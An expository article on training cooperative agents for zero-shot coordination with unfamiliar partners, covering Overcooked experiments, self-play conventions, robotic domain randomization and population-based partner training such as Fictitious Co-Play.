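# Environment randomization as a route to cooperation with unfamiliar humans

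## Cooperating with a partner never met in training

Environment randomization is a method of training artificial agents for cooperative tasks. The designer changes the setting of the task, such as the floor plan of a kitchen, for each round of practice, so that the agent cannot rely on habits that work in only one setting. The idea comes from domain randomization in robotics, where engineers vary a simulator in the same way to prepare robots for the real world. Researchers who apply the method to teamwork also hope for a less obvious benefit, that practice in many settings will prepare an agent to work with people it has never met.

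A kitchen with a narrow corridor around a central counter illustrates the difficulty of working with an unfamiliar partner. Two cooks can't pass each other in the corridor, so they block each other unless they both walk clockwise or both walk anticlockwise. Either direction works equally well, as long as they agree. In *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) observed people cooking in such a kitchen with agents that had trained only with other agents. For any given part of the job, the agents usually relied on one direction of travel. The people had no fixed preference, and they and the agents kept colliding until the human gave way.

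### The game and its score

Both cooks earn the same reward, which makes this a common-payoff game. Neither gains from the other's failure, so the only difficulty is coordinating. Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, describe it as a two-player cooperative Markov game. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions open to both players, a rule that determines the next state from the current state and both players' actions, a shared reward that depends on the same inputs, and a horizon, which is the number of time steps the game lasts. The starting state determines the layout by placing the walls, stoves and players, while the rules of movement and reward stay the same across layouts.

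A policy is a player's rule for choosing actions. Write $\pi_C$ for the policy of the cooperator (the agent in training), $\pi_p$ for the policy of its partner and $m$ for the layout. The score is the total reward that the pair can expect to collect:

$$S(\pi_p, \pi_C, m) = \mathbb{E}\big[R(s_0, a_0, b_0) + R(s_1, a_1, b_1) + \dots + R(s_H, a_H, b_H)\big]$$

Here $s_t$ is the state at step $t$, $a_t$ is the partner's action, $b_t$ is the cooperator's action, $R$ is the shared reward, and $H$ is the horizon. $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over randomness in the starting state and in the players' choices. The designer controls only $\pi_C$, and the partner's policy depends on who joins the cooperator in the kitchen.

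### Why self-play settles on one convention

In self-play an agent trains with a copy of itself, so training raises $S(\pi, \pi, m)$, the score when one policy fills both seats. Self-play has produced superhuman players of chess, Go and poker. In these zero-sum games one side's gain is the other's loss, and an unfamiliar opponent does little harm. Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues (2021) point out in *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* that all optimal policies in a two-player zero-sum game are interchangeable against optimal opponents. The agent does even better against a weak opponent. Carroll and colleagues give a small example in which an agent plans for the worst case and expects 3 points, but collects 7 because the human errs. In the common-payoff version, the agent goes for the branch worth 8, but the human again fails to play the expected part and both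 get 1.

Self-play also supplies more practice in zero-sum games than in cooperative ones. Jha and colleagues explain that in a zero-sum game each side gains by exploiting the other's weaknesses, which keeps producing new situations to learn from. In a cooperative game, once both copies have found a way of working that succeeds, neither gains by departing from it alone, so they stop exploring. They have then settled on a convention, one of several equally good ways to coordinate, which works only if both players follow it. Which convention they settle on, such as moving clockwise, depends on how the training run happens to start.

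*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the problem with a game in which two strangers each pull one of ten levers. If they pull the same lever, they score its value, and otherwise they score nothing. Nine levers are worth 1 point and one is worth 0.9. An agent trained by self-play learns to pull one of the nine and scores a perfect 1 with its own copy. Two agents from separate training runs match only one time in nine, for an average of about 0.11. If both had pulled the 0.9 lever, the only one that stands out, they would have scored 0.9 every time. Self-play never picks that lever because an agent paired with its own copy can always score more with one of the other nine.

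### Cross-play, and two names for the problem

Cross-play measures this failure. The experimenter runs the same training method several times from different random seeds, pairs agents from different runs, and compares their average score with their average when playing with copies of themselves. A large gap means the agents depend on what they worked out with their training partners. Hu and colleagues found an extreme case in Hanabi, a cooperative card game with a maximum of 25 points, in which players see everyone's cards but their own and must give each other hints. Agents trained with one strong self-play method averaged 23.97 points with copies of themselves and 2.52 in cross-play.

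Hu and colleagues also named the problem zero-shot coordination. Under their strict definition, the designers of different agents may agree on a learning method beforehand but not on anything it produces, and the agents must cooperate the first time they meet. Their method, other-play, trains each agent with a partner whose view of the game has been randomly relabelled, for instance by shuffling the colours of the cards, so that the agents gain nothing from arbitrary agreements about labels. In the lever game, agents trained this way choose the 0.9 lever.

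Ad hoc teamwork is the older and wider problem. Stone, Kaminka and colleagues (2010), in *Ad Hoc Autonomous Agent Teams*, introduced it with the example of strangers in a park who rush to help an injured cyclist without sharing a language or knowing who has a phone or can give first aid. They challenged researchers to build an agent that works well with previously unknown teammates, whatever their origin. Mirsky, Carlucho and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey of Ad Hoc Teamwork Research*, list three assumptions behind the problem: the agent could not coordinate with its teammates in advance, it cannot redesign how they behave, and all of them share an objective, though some may also have other aims.

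Treutlein and colleagues use the lever game to show that the two problems have different right answers. A zero-shot agent can assume that its partner has also prepared for meeting strangers, so it pulls the 0.9 lever. An ad hoc agent whose likely partners come from ordinary self-play should choose at random among the levers that pay 1, because none of those partners will ever pull the 0.9 lever. A person in a kitchen is an ad hoc partner, because they haven't agreed to any learning method. Many researchers nevertheless use "zero-shot coordination" for any first meeting, including those with humans, and use cross-play as a convenient substitute for such meetings.

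Cross-play between agents trained from different seeds is a fairly good stand-in for play with unfamiliar agents, but a less reliable one for play with people. In *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026) built 11 competent versions of other-play that differed in details of the code. Agents from different versions cooperated about as well as agents from the same one (4.85 against 4.89 points in the card game Yokai). Hu and colleagues tested play with people by asking 20 members of a board game club to play Hanabi with two bots. The self-play bot averaged 9.15 with the club members, although it had scored 20.99 in cross-play with agents that differed from it only in their seed. The other-play bot averaged 15.75 with the club members. A high cross-play score is therefore little guarantee that a bot will play well with people, though a low score is a bad sign.

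### Overcooked

Most experiments on the subject use a simplified version of the video game Overcooked, which Carroll and colleagues built for their 2019 study. Two cooks move about a small grid. They put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps for the soup to cook, tip it onto a plate and carry it to a serving counter. Each soup served earns the team 20 points. At every step a cook can move in one of four directions, stand still, or "interact" with whatever is in front of it to pick up, put down or serve an item. Both players see the whole kitchen. A standard game lasts 400 steps.

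The five standard layouts pose different problems, and self-play agents fail much more in some than in others. For *OvercookedV2*, Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025) trained ten self-play agents on each layout and recorded the average points they scored with copies of themselves and with one another.

| Layout | What it demands | Self-play | Cross-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | Staying out of each other's way in a tight shared space | 259 | 257 |
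| Asymmetric Advantages | Dividing the work so that each cook does what its side of the kitchen favours | 278 | 278 |
| Coordination Ring | Agreeing on a direction around a narrow loop | 214 | 96 |
| Forced Coordination | Handing items over, since neither cook can make and serve a soup alone | 199 | 138 |
| Counter Circuit | Seeing that it is quicker to pass onions across the middle counter than to carry them round | 163 | 59 |

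In the first two kitchens, an agent does as well with a partner from another training run as with a copy of itself. In Counter Circuit, the average falls from about eight soups with a copy to three with a partner from another run. Results there vary widely. Some of the unfamiliar pairs do as well as copies, many do poorly, and a few serve almost nothing. An average over all five layouts can therefore look respectable even when the agent fails in the kitchens where coordination is hard.

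### The first test with people

Carroll and colleagues tested whether agents that play very well with agents like themselves also play well with humans. They recorded pairs of people playing, with between 12 and 17 usable games per layout, and split the recordings into two halves. From each half they built a model of a human player by behaviour cloning, which means training a network to predict what the person did in each state. They used one model as a practice partner during training and the other, the human proxy, only in the tests, where it stood in for a real person.

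They then compared agents trained by self-play, agents trained in a population of three that practised with one another, and agents that had practised with the first human model. Each agent played 100 games with the proxy, and they repeated the training from five seeds. The self-play and population agents scored far less with the proxy than with themselves, and struggled to match even a plain imitation of human play. The agents that had practised with the human model did much better.

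Some of the loss was unavoidable because the proxy was a weaker cook than the agents. To estimate what a well-prepared partner could achieve with the proxy, Carroll and colleagues trained another agent directly with it. The self-play agents did much worse with the proxy than this agent did, so the proxy's weakness does not explain the whole drop.

The pattern was the same with real people, but weaker. Sixty participants recruited online each played all five layouts with one type of agent. The agent trained with a human model scored higher than both rivals in three layouts and about the same as the better rival in the other two. Over all layouts, its advantage was statistically significant against self-play (p = .01) and the population agents (p < .01). These figures exclude 41 games, because some participants did nothing and many obstructed the agent, apparently to see where it would fail.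 With all the data included, the advantage over self-play fell just short of significance (p = .06). Carroll and colleagues suspect that people also narrowed the gap by adapting to the agents. In Cramped Room, for instance, self-play agents always carried a finished soup along the same path, and participants learned to stay out of the way, which the proxy could not do.

Researchers have since treated the study as evidence that cooperative agents need to learn about humans, but it also contains another explanation for its result. A model cloned from human play acts more erratically than a polished agent, so an agent that trains with one encounters a wider range of states. Perhaps that variety helped, whether or not the model resembled a person. Carroll and colleagues thought this unlikely but did not rule it out, and later evidence makes it more plausible. When Gessler and colleagues started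 self-play games from a wide range of mid-game situations, without ever training two different agents together, the gap between self-play and cross-play in Forced Coordination shrank from 61 points to 8. Many of the failures in Overcooked that look like clashes of convention may instead happen because an agent is in a situation it has never seen.

### A new partner and a new kitchen

All of the agents described so far worked with new partners in the kitchen they had trained in, but a household robot would face unfamiliar people and unfamiliar rooms together. The partner and the environment can each be familiar or new, which gives four combinations.

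| | Familiar environment | Novel environment |
|---|---|---|
| **Familiar partner** | The agent works with its training partner in its training kitchen: the self-play score | The same pair moves to a kitchen neither has seen |
| **Novel partner** | A stranger joins the agent in its training kitchen: ordinary cross-play, and the 2019 study with people | A stranger and the agent meet in a kitchen that is new to the agent |

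In 2010, Stone and colleagues proposed an evaluation that draws both a task and a set of teammates at random. However, in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) count more than 700 papers that use the game Overcooked to study zero-shot coordination, and report that almost all of them vary only the partner. They call a change in both partner and environment "socio-situational shift".

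Some of the best recent results also involve a new partner in a known task. In *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues, 2026), large language models wrote policies as program code, tested them in self-play and revised them. The resulting policies achieved the highest cross-play scores to date on Yokai and on OvercookedV2, a harder successor to the cooking game, in which players must share hidden information. The models had the rules and a working copy of the game to experiment with before their policies were paired with unfamiliar partners.

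Environment randomization varies the kitchen layout during training but not the partner, yet its advocates expect it to help agents cooperate with new partners. Carroll and colleagues had wanted to train a single agent on arbitrary layouts, and guessed that self-play agents might then have to learn the more general ways of coordinating that people use. The question is whether an agent can learn to cooperate with people it has never met by practising in many different environments, and whether this works as well as practising with many different partners or modelling the partner during play.

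## Domain randomization in robotics and its limits

A robot that learns by trial and error needs many trials, which are slow on real hardware and sometimes damage it. Engineers therefore prefer to train robots in simulators. But no simulator exactly reproduces real friction, motor delays or camera images, and roboticists call this mismatch the reality gap. A policy trained in one fixed simulator often depends on details that exist only there, much as a self-play agent depends on the habits of its own copy. Domain randomization is an attempt to cross the gap without making the simulator more accurate.

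The designer chooses which simulator settings to vary, such as the mass of an object or the friction of a table, and a distribution from which to draw them. Each training episode takes place under a fresh draw. Write $\mu$ for one complete list of settings and $\rho$ for the distribution. Peng, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2017), in *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization*, train a policy $\pi$ to maximize

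$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\mu \sim \rho}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim p(\tau \mid \pi, \mu)}\big[r_0 + r_1 + \dots + r_{T-1}\big]\Big]$$

Here $\tau$ is one attempt at the task, $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, and $T$ is the number of steps. The inner average is the policy's expected total reward in a simulator with settings $\mu$. The outer average is taken over all the settings the designer might draw. In a cooperative game, the layout $m$ would replace $\mu$.

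In *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017) express the hope behind the method: with enough variety in training, "the real world may appear to the model as just another variation". The formula does not guarantee this, because the real world does not appear in it. A high score suggests good real-world performance only if $\rho$ produces settings like the real ones often enough. And since the score is an average, a policy can raise it by doing well in common settings, even if it does poorly in rare ones.

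### From noisy simulations to varied appearance and physics

*Evolutionary Robotics and the Radical Envelope-of-Noise Hypothesis* (Jakobi, 1997) set out the method well before the rise of deep learning. Jakobi worked with artificial evolution, in which a program repeatedly copies and mutates the robot controllers that score best. This requires hundreds of thousands of tests. Other researchers had needed 65 hours to evolve even simple collision avoidance on a real robot.

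Jakobi divided a simulation into two parts. The "base set" consists of the interactions the robot needs for its task, such as how its wheels respond to motor commands. Everything else is there only because the simulator has to contain some value for it. Jakobi's rule was to vary this second part so wildly that no controller could rely on it, and to vary the base set slightly, by about the simulator's likely error. The changes had to come between trials. In earlier experiments, Jakobi and colleagues had added the same extra noise to every trial, and some controllers evolved to use the noise. These controllers succeeded in simulation but failed badly on the real robot.

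The first test was a memory task for a wheeled robot less than 6 cm across. The robot drove down a corridor, passed a light on one side, and had to turn towards that side when it reached a T-junction. Instead of modelling the junction, the simulator moved the robot abruptly from one straight corridor into another and supplied arbitrary sensor readings for the stretch of wall where the junction should have been. Jakobi also varied the width of the corridor, the robot's starting angle and the length of the lit stretch. The evolved controller turned the correct way in all 60 trials on the real robot, including 20 in a corridor narrower than any in the simulation.

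In the second test, a robot with a camera had to drive towards a white triangle and avoid a white square while lamps overhead flashed at different rates. The simulator did not model the lamps. It ensured only that the shapes were brighter than the walls, and varied the exact brightness of every pixel in several different ways. The controller succeeded in 195 of 200 real trials. Controllers that had evolved on the physical robot had been about 80% reliable in steady lighting, and failed completely once the lamps were on. (Jakobi had also changed the design of the controller, so the simulator may not deserve all the credit.)

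*Robot Learning from Randomized Simulations* (2021), a review of the field, traces some of these ideas back to the early 1990s. According to the review, recent methods differ from early ones in that they directly change the simulator's parameters. Jakobi already came close to this by varying corridors and wheel speeds.

Tobin and colleagues applied the same reasoning to deep neural networks and camera images twenty years after Jakobi. They trained a network only on crude computer-generated pictures, then used it to locate a given object on a table from a single ordinary photograph. From one training picture to the next, they varied the lighting, the camera position, the colours and patterns of every surface, and the number of irrelevant objects on the table. The patterns were flat colours, gradients and checks that looked nothing like real materials. In 480 real photographs, the network located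 objects to within about 1.5 cm on average, compared with 0.3 to 0.5 cm in simulation. A robot arm that relied on its estimates picked up the right object in 38 of 40 attempts on cluttered tables. Accuracy dropped considerably when the training pictures used fewer than 1,000 different patterns, even though the number of pictures stayed at 10,000.

Peng and colleagues varied the physics instead of the appearance. Their robot arm learned in simulation to push a puck to a random spot on a table. They randomized 95 parameters, including the mass of each part of the arm, which varied from a quarter to four times its normal value, and the damping of each joint, which varied from a fifth to twenty times. They also varied the puck's mass and friction, the height of the table, the noise in the sensors and the delay between actions.

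The researchers made little effort to match the simulator to the real arm, and the same commands moved the real and simulated joints along visibly different paths. The policy still succeeded in 89% of 28 attempts on the real arm, close to its 91% in simulation. It did equally well after they stuck a packet of crisps to the underside of the puck, which made it slide more easily.

### Robust policies and adaptive policies

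A policy can cope with varied settings by being robust or adaptive. A robust policy uses one behaviour that works acceptably in all of them, while an adaptive policy infers its current setting from recent experience and adjusts its behaviour.

For some kinds of variation, the designer needs only robustness. *Unsupervised Feature Learning for Manipulation with Contrastive Domain Randomization* (2021) describes an image as the product of relevant properties, such as an object's position, and irrelevant ones, such as its texture. If the correct answer does not depend on texture, training on many textures pushes the network towards ignoring it, with no loss of relevant information.

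Physical properties are different because the best action often depends on them. Suppose a robot pushes boxes along a floor that is equally likely to be rough or smooth and looks the same either way. A hard push works only on the rough floor, and a gentle one only on the smooth floor. The robot makes $H$ pushes and earns a point for each success. A policy that responds only to the current observation has to choose every push in the same way, so it averages $H/2$ points over the two floors, whatever mixture of hard and gentle pushes it uses. A policy with memory can use the result of the first push to get all the others right, which earns at least $H-1$ points.

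Peng and colleagues compared policies with and without memory on the puck task.

| Policy | Success in simulation | Success on the real arm | Real attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network, which carries a learned memory from step to step | 91% | 89% | 28 |
| Network that receives the last eight states and actions | 87% | 70% | 20 |
| Network that receives only the current state | 83% | 67% | 12 |
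| Network that receives only the current state, trained without randomization | 51% | 0% | 10 |

Randomization made the larger difference, since the policy trained without it never succeeded on the real arm. The learned memory appears to have added about another 20 percentage points to the success rate, although a dozen or two attempts per policy are too few to measure its benefit precisely.

The recurrent network performs implicit system identification. System identification means estimating a real system's physical properties from its behaviour. Peng and colleagues contrast their design with an earlier one, in which a separate module predicts properties such as mass and friction and passes the predictions to the policy, so the designer must decide beforehand which properties matter. In the recurrent network, training determines what the memory retains, which can be anything that helps with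 pushing. The policy never receives the true parameters. A second network, which evaluates the policy's actions during training, does receive them, which makes its feedback less noisy.

Chen, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer*, give a mathematical account of why memory matters. They treat the simulator as a set of possible worlds that share the same states, actions and rewards but respond differently to the same action. Each episode takes place in a world drawn at random, and the agent does not know which one. They assume that the real world, $M^*$, belongs to the set, and that training finds the policy with the best average score. They measure how much that policy loses in reality:

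$$\text{Gap}(\pi) = V^{*}_{M^*} - V^{\pi}_{M^*}$$

The first term is the highest total reward that any policy could expect in the real world, and the second is what $\pi$ can expect there. If the set contains $M$ worlds and the task lasts $H$ steps, they prove that the gap is at most of the order of

$$D\sqrt{M^3 H \log (MH)}$$

where $D$ is a limit on how long it takes to get from any state to any other. The loss grows roughly with the square root of $H$, so the loss per step shrinks towards zero as the task gets longer. Without memory, the worst-case loss grows in proportion to $H$, as it does in the example of the two floors. If every pair of worlds differs clearly in the result of at least one action, the policy can tell them apart quickly, and its loss grows only with a power of the logarithm of $H$.

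The proof compares the randomized policy with a simple policy that loses at most $C$ in each of the $M$ worlds, for instance by first trying actions that reveal which world it is in and then behaving optimally for that world. The randomized policy has the best average score, so its average loss is at most $C$ and its losses over all the worlds add up to at most $MC$. Because no loss is negative, its loss in the real world is also at most $MC$, whichever world that is.

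The limit $D$ matters as much as the memory does, because it ensures that the agent can always recover from a mistake in reasonable time. Chen and colleagues prove that without this limit the loss can again grow in proportion to $H$. An agent that breaks an irreplaceable object while testing its strength has no later chance to use what it learned. Memory therefore helps most in tasks where the agent can recover from early errors.

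### Widening the ranges automatically

Peng and colleagues chose their ranges by hand and kept them fixed. Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues at OpenAI developed a program that adjusts the ranges during training (*Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, 2019). They trained a policy to manipulate a Rubik's cube with a five-fingered robot hand. An existing solver chose which faces to turn, so the policy only had to learn to turn them without dropping the cube.

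The method, Automatic Domain Randomization, gives every parameter a lower limit $l_i$ and an upper limit $u_i$, and works as follows.

1. At the start of policy training, each range contains a single value, which comes from calibrating the simulator against the real hand.
2. In some episodes, the program picks one parameter at random and sets it to its lower or upper limit. It draws the others from their current ranges. Akkaya and colleagues call this boundary sampling. The policy attempts the task, and the program stores its score in a list for that particular limit.
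3. When the list is long enough, the program averages the scores. If the average reaches a high threshold, the program moves the limit outwards by a fixed step, which widens the range. If the average is at or below a low threshold, it moves the limit inwards. Otherwise it leaves the limit where it is. It then clears the list.
4. In the remaining episodes, the program draws every parameter from its current range, and the policy trains in the resulting simulator.

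For the hand, the thresholds refer to the number of goals that the policy achieves in an episode. The simulator therefore becomes more varied only as the policy proves able to cope, and each limit moves at its own pace. Akkaya and colleagues summarize the overall breadth of $d$ ranges as the average logarithm of their widths:

$$\frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d}\log(u_i - l_i)$$

To test the hand, the researchers gave it a solved cube and had it carry out a fixed scrambling sequence. This is as difficult as solving the cube from that scramble. The sequence has 26 quarter-turns of a face and 17 flips of the whole cube. They tested each policy ten times and counted how often it completed half of the sequence and how often it completed all of it.

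| Training | Average number of turns and flips | Half scramble | Full scramble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed ranges chosen by hand, two weeks | 1.8 | 0% | 0% |
| Automatic ranges, two weeks | 3.8 | 0% | 0% |
| Automatic ranges, several months | 17.8 | 30% | 10% |
| Automatic ranges, several months, slightly wider | 26.8 | 60% | 20% |

Almost any scrambled cube takes fewer than 26 quarter-turns to solve, so the full sequence is close to the worst case. The best policy completed it in only two of ten attempts. These tests used a cube with built-in sensors that reported the angles of its faces. When the policy relied on cameras alone, it completed half the sequence twice but never completed the full sequence.

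The table overstates the effect of the automatic ranges, because the two best policies had also trained for months on far more computers. Only the first two rows are a fair comparison, and neither of those policies solved anything. A simpler task gives better evidence. Akkaya and colleagues trained the hand to turn a block to one target orientation after another, up to 50 in a row. With equal training time and the same network, the policy with automatic ranges averaged 13.3 successes on the real hand, compared with 2.7 for the policy with fixed ranges. The fixed-range policy had done slightly better in simulation, 42.5 to 40.5, so its simulation score didn't predict its poor performance on the real hand.

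Akkaya and colleagues also tested whether it matters that the ranges widen gradually, or only how wide they end up. They trained new policies from scratch on four fixed sets of ranges, each taken from a different stage of the automatic method. The policy with gradually widening ranges improved much faster than all four, and the wider the fixed ranges, the longer training took. They suspect that a hard enough task with wide enough ranges would be impossible to learn from scratch, because the policy would succeed too rarely to learn. They ran this comparison only in simulation, so it concerns the speed of learning more than performance on a real robot.

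The cube policy also had a memory, and several experiments indicate that the policy used it to adapt. Over 10,000 simulated trials, the first flip of the cube took about 1.6 seconds longer than later flips, which settled at around 4 seconds. When the experimenters erased the memory partway through, the flips slowed down and then sped up again. The same happened when they suddenly changed the physics. Disabling a finger joint caused a jump in failures, followed by a gradual but incomplete recovery. The timings include only trials with 50 completed flips, because otherwise trials in the hardest settings would have dropped out early, and even a policy that learned nothing would have seemed to get faster.

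They then trained small networks to judge from the memory whether the cube was larger or smaller than average. At the start of a trial, the networks were no more accurate than chance. After the hand had handled the cube for a few seconds, they were right more than 80% of the time. Predictions of the cube's mass were little better than chance, perhaps because mass matters less when the hand turns the cube slowly.

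### Choosing which settings to practise

Drawing training settings from a wide range does not guarantee useful practice. In *Active Domain Randomization*, Mehta, Diaz and colleagues (2019) asked whether all randomly drawn settings are equally useful for training. They trained agents to land a simulated spacecraft softly and varied the power of its main engine between 8 and 20 (the default is 13). Agents that drew their training settings uniformly from the whole range still failed with weak engines, which make landing harder. Agents that practised only with engines between 8 and 11 did better across the entire range, including with powerful engines they had never used.

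In that example, the researchers knew which settings were hard. Nobody knows this when dozens of parameters interact, so Mehta and colleagues built a sampler that searches for hard settings. The agent attempts the task in each setting the sampler proposes and in a standard reference simulator. A separate network, the discriminator, learns to tell the two kinds of attempt apart. The sampler earns a reward when the discriminator can recognize the attempt from the proposed setting, since this means the agent is behaving unusually there. The agent then trains in the proposed settings. As it masters them, it behaves more as it does in the reference simulator, so the reward falls and the sampler moves on to other settings.

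On the landing task, the sampler chose settings almost uniformly for the first 650,000 steps. It then concentrated on powerful engines, which the agent was struggling with at the time, and later moved on to weak ones. By the end of training, the agent did almost as well as agents trained on the hand-picked range.

Mehta and colleagues also simulated an arm that pushes a puck, and restricted training to fairly easy settings. Only a quarter of these let the puck keep sliding after a push, as the harder test settings did. The sampler drew more often from that quarter. The resulting policies outperformed policies trained on uniformly sampled settings in all but one of the test regions, and their results varied less. The uniformly trained policies sometimes lost skills they had learned earlier in training.

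Both methods are abbreviated ADR, but Automatic Domain Randomization sets how far the ranges extend, while Active Domain Randomization selects settings within fixed ranges for extra practice. Active Domain Randomization also relies on the designer to exclude unsolvable settings. With other settings at their defaults, the spacecraft cannot land if its engine power is below 7.5, and Mehta and colleagues set the bottom of the range at 8. A sampler free to go lower might keep proposing useless engines, because an agent would presumably behave very unusually with one.

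### How randomization fails

The clearest failures come from ranges that are too narrow. Peng and colleagues retrained their puck-pushing policy several times, each time leaving out one source of variation, and tested the results on the real arm. The success rate was 89% with everything varied, 64% with the masses of the arm's parts held fixed, 48% with the puck's friction held fixed, and 29% with the delay between actions held fixed. A designer might have expected friction to matter more than timing in a pushing task. When a policy fails on a real robot, it is usually hard to tell which missing variation was responsible, and Mehta and colleagues point out that engineers often adjust the ranges by trial and error.

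A range can also be reasonably wide but centred on the wrong values. An earlier OpenAI policy for turning the block averaged 18.8 successes in a row on the robot hand. When Akkaya and colleagues ran the same policy on their updated equipment, it averaged 4.0. They attribute the drop to changes in the hand and the simulation since the first test. The original ranges came from months of manual tuning to one robot, and some of their success evidently depended on that tuning.

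Other failures involve things that the simulator does not represent at all. Tobin and colleagues trained a version of their network on pictures without irrelevant objects. It was almost as accurate as the full version when the target stood alone on the table, but with other objects nearby, its average error was 7.2 cm, against 1.8 cm for the full version. Similarly, when Peng and colleagues removed the simulated sensor noise, success on the real arm fell to 25%.

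Sometimes a simulator's structure is wrong in a way that no choice of parameters can fix. In OpenAI's original model of its robot hand, the two outer joints of each finger always moved by about the same amount. In the real hand, as in a human one, the joint nearer the palm bends first. Akkaya and colleagues had to rebuild that part of the model with simulated tendons and pulleys. They also disturbed the simulation with the output of randomly generated neural networks to allow for effects they had not thought of.

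Policies sometimes cope with changes that were absent from training. OpenAI's robot hand could still turn and flip the cube with a rubber glove on or several fingers tied together, though the researchers did not measure how often this worked. Jakobi's robot coped with its unusually narrow corridor. But these successes are hard to predict, and a designer who wants protection against a particular change has to anticipate it.

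Varying everything as widely as possible can make a task too hard to learn or reduce the policy's performance. Jakobi found that the controller design from the earlier triangle experiments never evolved into a reliable controller in the randomized simulator, despite repeated runs, and had to replace it with a more flexible design. Even a policy that does learn may perform less well. In simulation, the vision network for OpenAI's cube misjudged the cube's orientation by 6.5 degrees when trained with randomization and by 4.0 degrees without it. Randomization was still well worthwhile in that case, because the errors on real images were 7.8 degrees with it and 128.8 degrees without it. In a control task, the policy may become too cautious. If a slow movement is safe in every setting and a fast one is disastrous in a few, training a policy that cannot tell the settings apart will tend to favor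 moving slowly in all of them.

Theory gives another reason not to randomize too widely. When there are infinitely many possible worlds, Chen and colleagues' upper bound on the loss is inversely proportional to the probability of drawing a world close to the real one. Doubling the ranges of ten independent parameters makes such a draw about a thousand times less likely ($2^{10} = 1024$) and raises the bound by the same factor. This is a worst-case result, and the actual loss can be much smaller. Peng and colleagues succeeded with 95 parameters, presumably because most of them have little effect on how to push a puck. But Chen and colleagues also prove that if too few of the simulated worlds resemble the real one, even the best policy from domain randomization can lose a fixed share of the achievable reward at every step.

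### Combining randomization with real measurements

Because of these drawbacks, engineers rarely rely on randomization alone. According to Chen and colleagues, they usually build a reasonably faithful simulator, calibrate it against the physical system, and randomize around the calibrated values. Calibration puts the ranges in roughly the right place so that randomization can cover the remaining error.

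Akkaya and colleagues followed this procedure for the robot hand. They sent the same sequence of commands to the real and simulated hands, recorded the joint positions, and adjusted the simulator to make the two recordings match as closely as possible. They report that this improved performance significantly. The cube's internal friction and slight elasticity made it harder to model, so they matched it only roughly and relied on the automatic widening of the ranges to cover the remaining differences.

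Data from the real robot can also guide the ranges during training. *Robust Reinforcement Learning-based Autonomous Driving Agent for Simulation and Real World* (2020) describes earlier work in which researchers repeatedly compared a policy's behaviour in simulation with its behaviour on the robot, and shifted the distribution of simulated settings to bring the two closer. This makes the ranges less likely to be off-centre, but it requires access to the place where the robot will work.

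*Safe Domain Randomization via Uncertainty-Aware Out-of-Distribution Detection and Policy Adaptation* (2025) describes a procedure similar to that of Peng and colleagues. Each training episode uses newly drawn physical properties, sensor noise and visual conditions, and the policy is expected to work in reality if the true values lie within the training ranges. As its title indicates, the paper adds a way to detect conditions unlike those in training and adapt the policy to them, so the robot does not have to rely entirely on the designer to anticipate the conditions it will meet.

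Robot engineers use measurements to decide where to centre their randomization ranges. Carroll and colleagues did something similar for cooperation when they built practice partners from recordings of human play, in effect calibrating the simulated partners against real people. Advocates of environment randomization hope to do without such data, and so give up the equivalent step.

### Lessons to test on cooperation

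The robotics results suggest five rules for anyone who wants to train a cooperative agent in varied environments.

- Cover the target. The training kitchens should include the kinds of coordination problem that the agent will face with people, such as narrow loops and counters that separate the cooks.
- Keep the tasks solvable. An agent learns nothing about teamwork in a kitchen where neither cook can reach the stove.
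- Widen gradually. An agent that starts with the full variety of kitchens may serve too few soups to learn how to make them.
- Give the policy memory. A partner's habits are like the friction of a table, in that the agent cannot see them at first but can infer them from what happens.
- Expect no protection against what is not varied. Self-play across many kitchens never varies the partner, and nothing in the robotics evidence directly implies that an agent trained in this way will cope with a stranger.

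## Varying the partner and modelling the partner

If randomization prepares an agent only for what the designer varies, the obvious way to prepare it for strangers is to vary its partner during training. Population-based training does this, and is the most common approach. The main alternative is partner modelling, in which the agent works out during play what sort of partner it has and responds accordingly.

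To the cooperator, a partner with a fixed policy is simply part of the environment. Write $T(s' \mid s, a, b)$ for the probability that state $s'$ follows state $s$ when the partner takes action $a$ and the cooperator takes action $b$. Averaging over the partner's choices gives

$$T_{\pi_p}(s' \mid s, b) = \sum_a \pi_p(a \mid s)\, T(s' \mid s, a, b)$$

The cooperator now faces a one-player task, in which a new partner amounts to new physics. Population-based training randomizes this physics. For each episode it draws a partner from a pool $P$, while the kitchen $m_0$ stays the same, and it looks for the policy with the best average score:

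$$\max_{\pi_C}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi_p \sim P}\big[S(\pi_p, \pi_C, m_0)\big]$$

This objective is the same as the robot engineers', except that it varies partners instead of masses and friction. It has the same weakness, because a high average score predicts success with people only if some partners in the pool behave enough like people.

### Fictitious Co-Play

*Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* (Strouse, McKee and colleagues, 2021) presents Fictitious Co-Play (FCP) as a continuation of work on varied training conditions, including domain randomization. The population that Carroll and colleagues tested in 2019 had trained together, which encourages agents to play alike. FCP instead trains the partners separately.

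1. Train 32 agents by self-play, each from a different random seed and without contact with the others. They can settle on different conventions.
2. Save three copies of each agent: one before any training, one when it reaches half its final score, and one at the end. This produces 96 partners of varying skill at no extra training cost.
3. Freeze these partners and train a new agent with a memory, which plays each episode with a partner drawn at random from the pool.

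The new agent learns a best response to the pool, meaning the policy that scores highest while the partners' policies stay fixed. Because only the new agent is learning, it has to adapt to its partners.

Strouse and colleagues tested the agents with three kinds of held-out partner. They also trained versions of FCP without the early copies, and tried varying the partners' neural networks instead. The table gives the average number of soups per game across five kitchens.

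| Test partner | All three copies | Finished agents only | Finished agents with varied networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human proxy | 10.6 | 4.7 | 7.0 |
| Skilled self-play agents | 11.2 | 6.9 | 8.6 |
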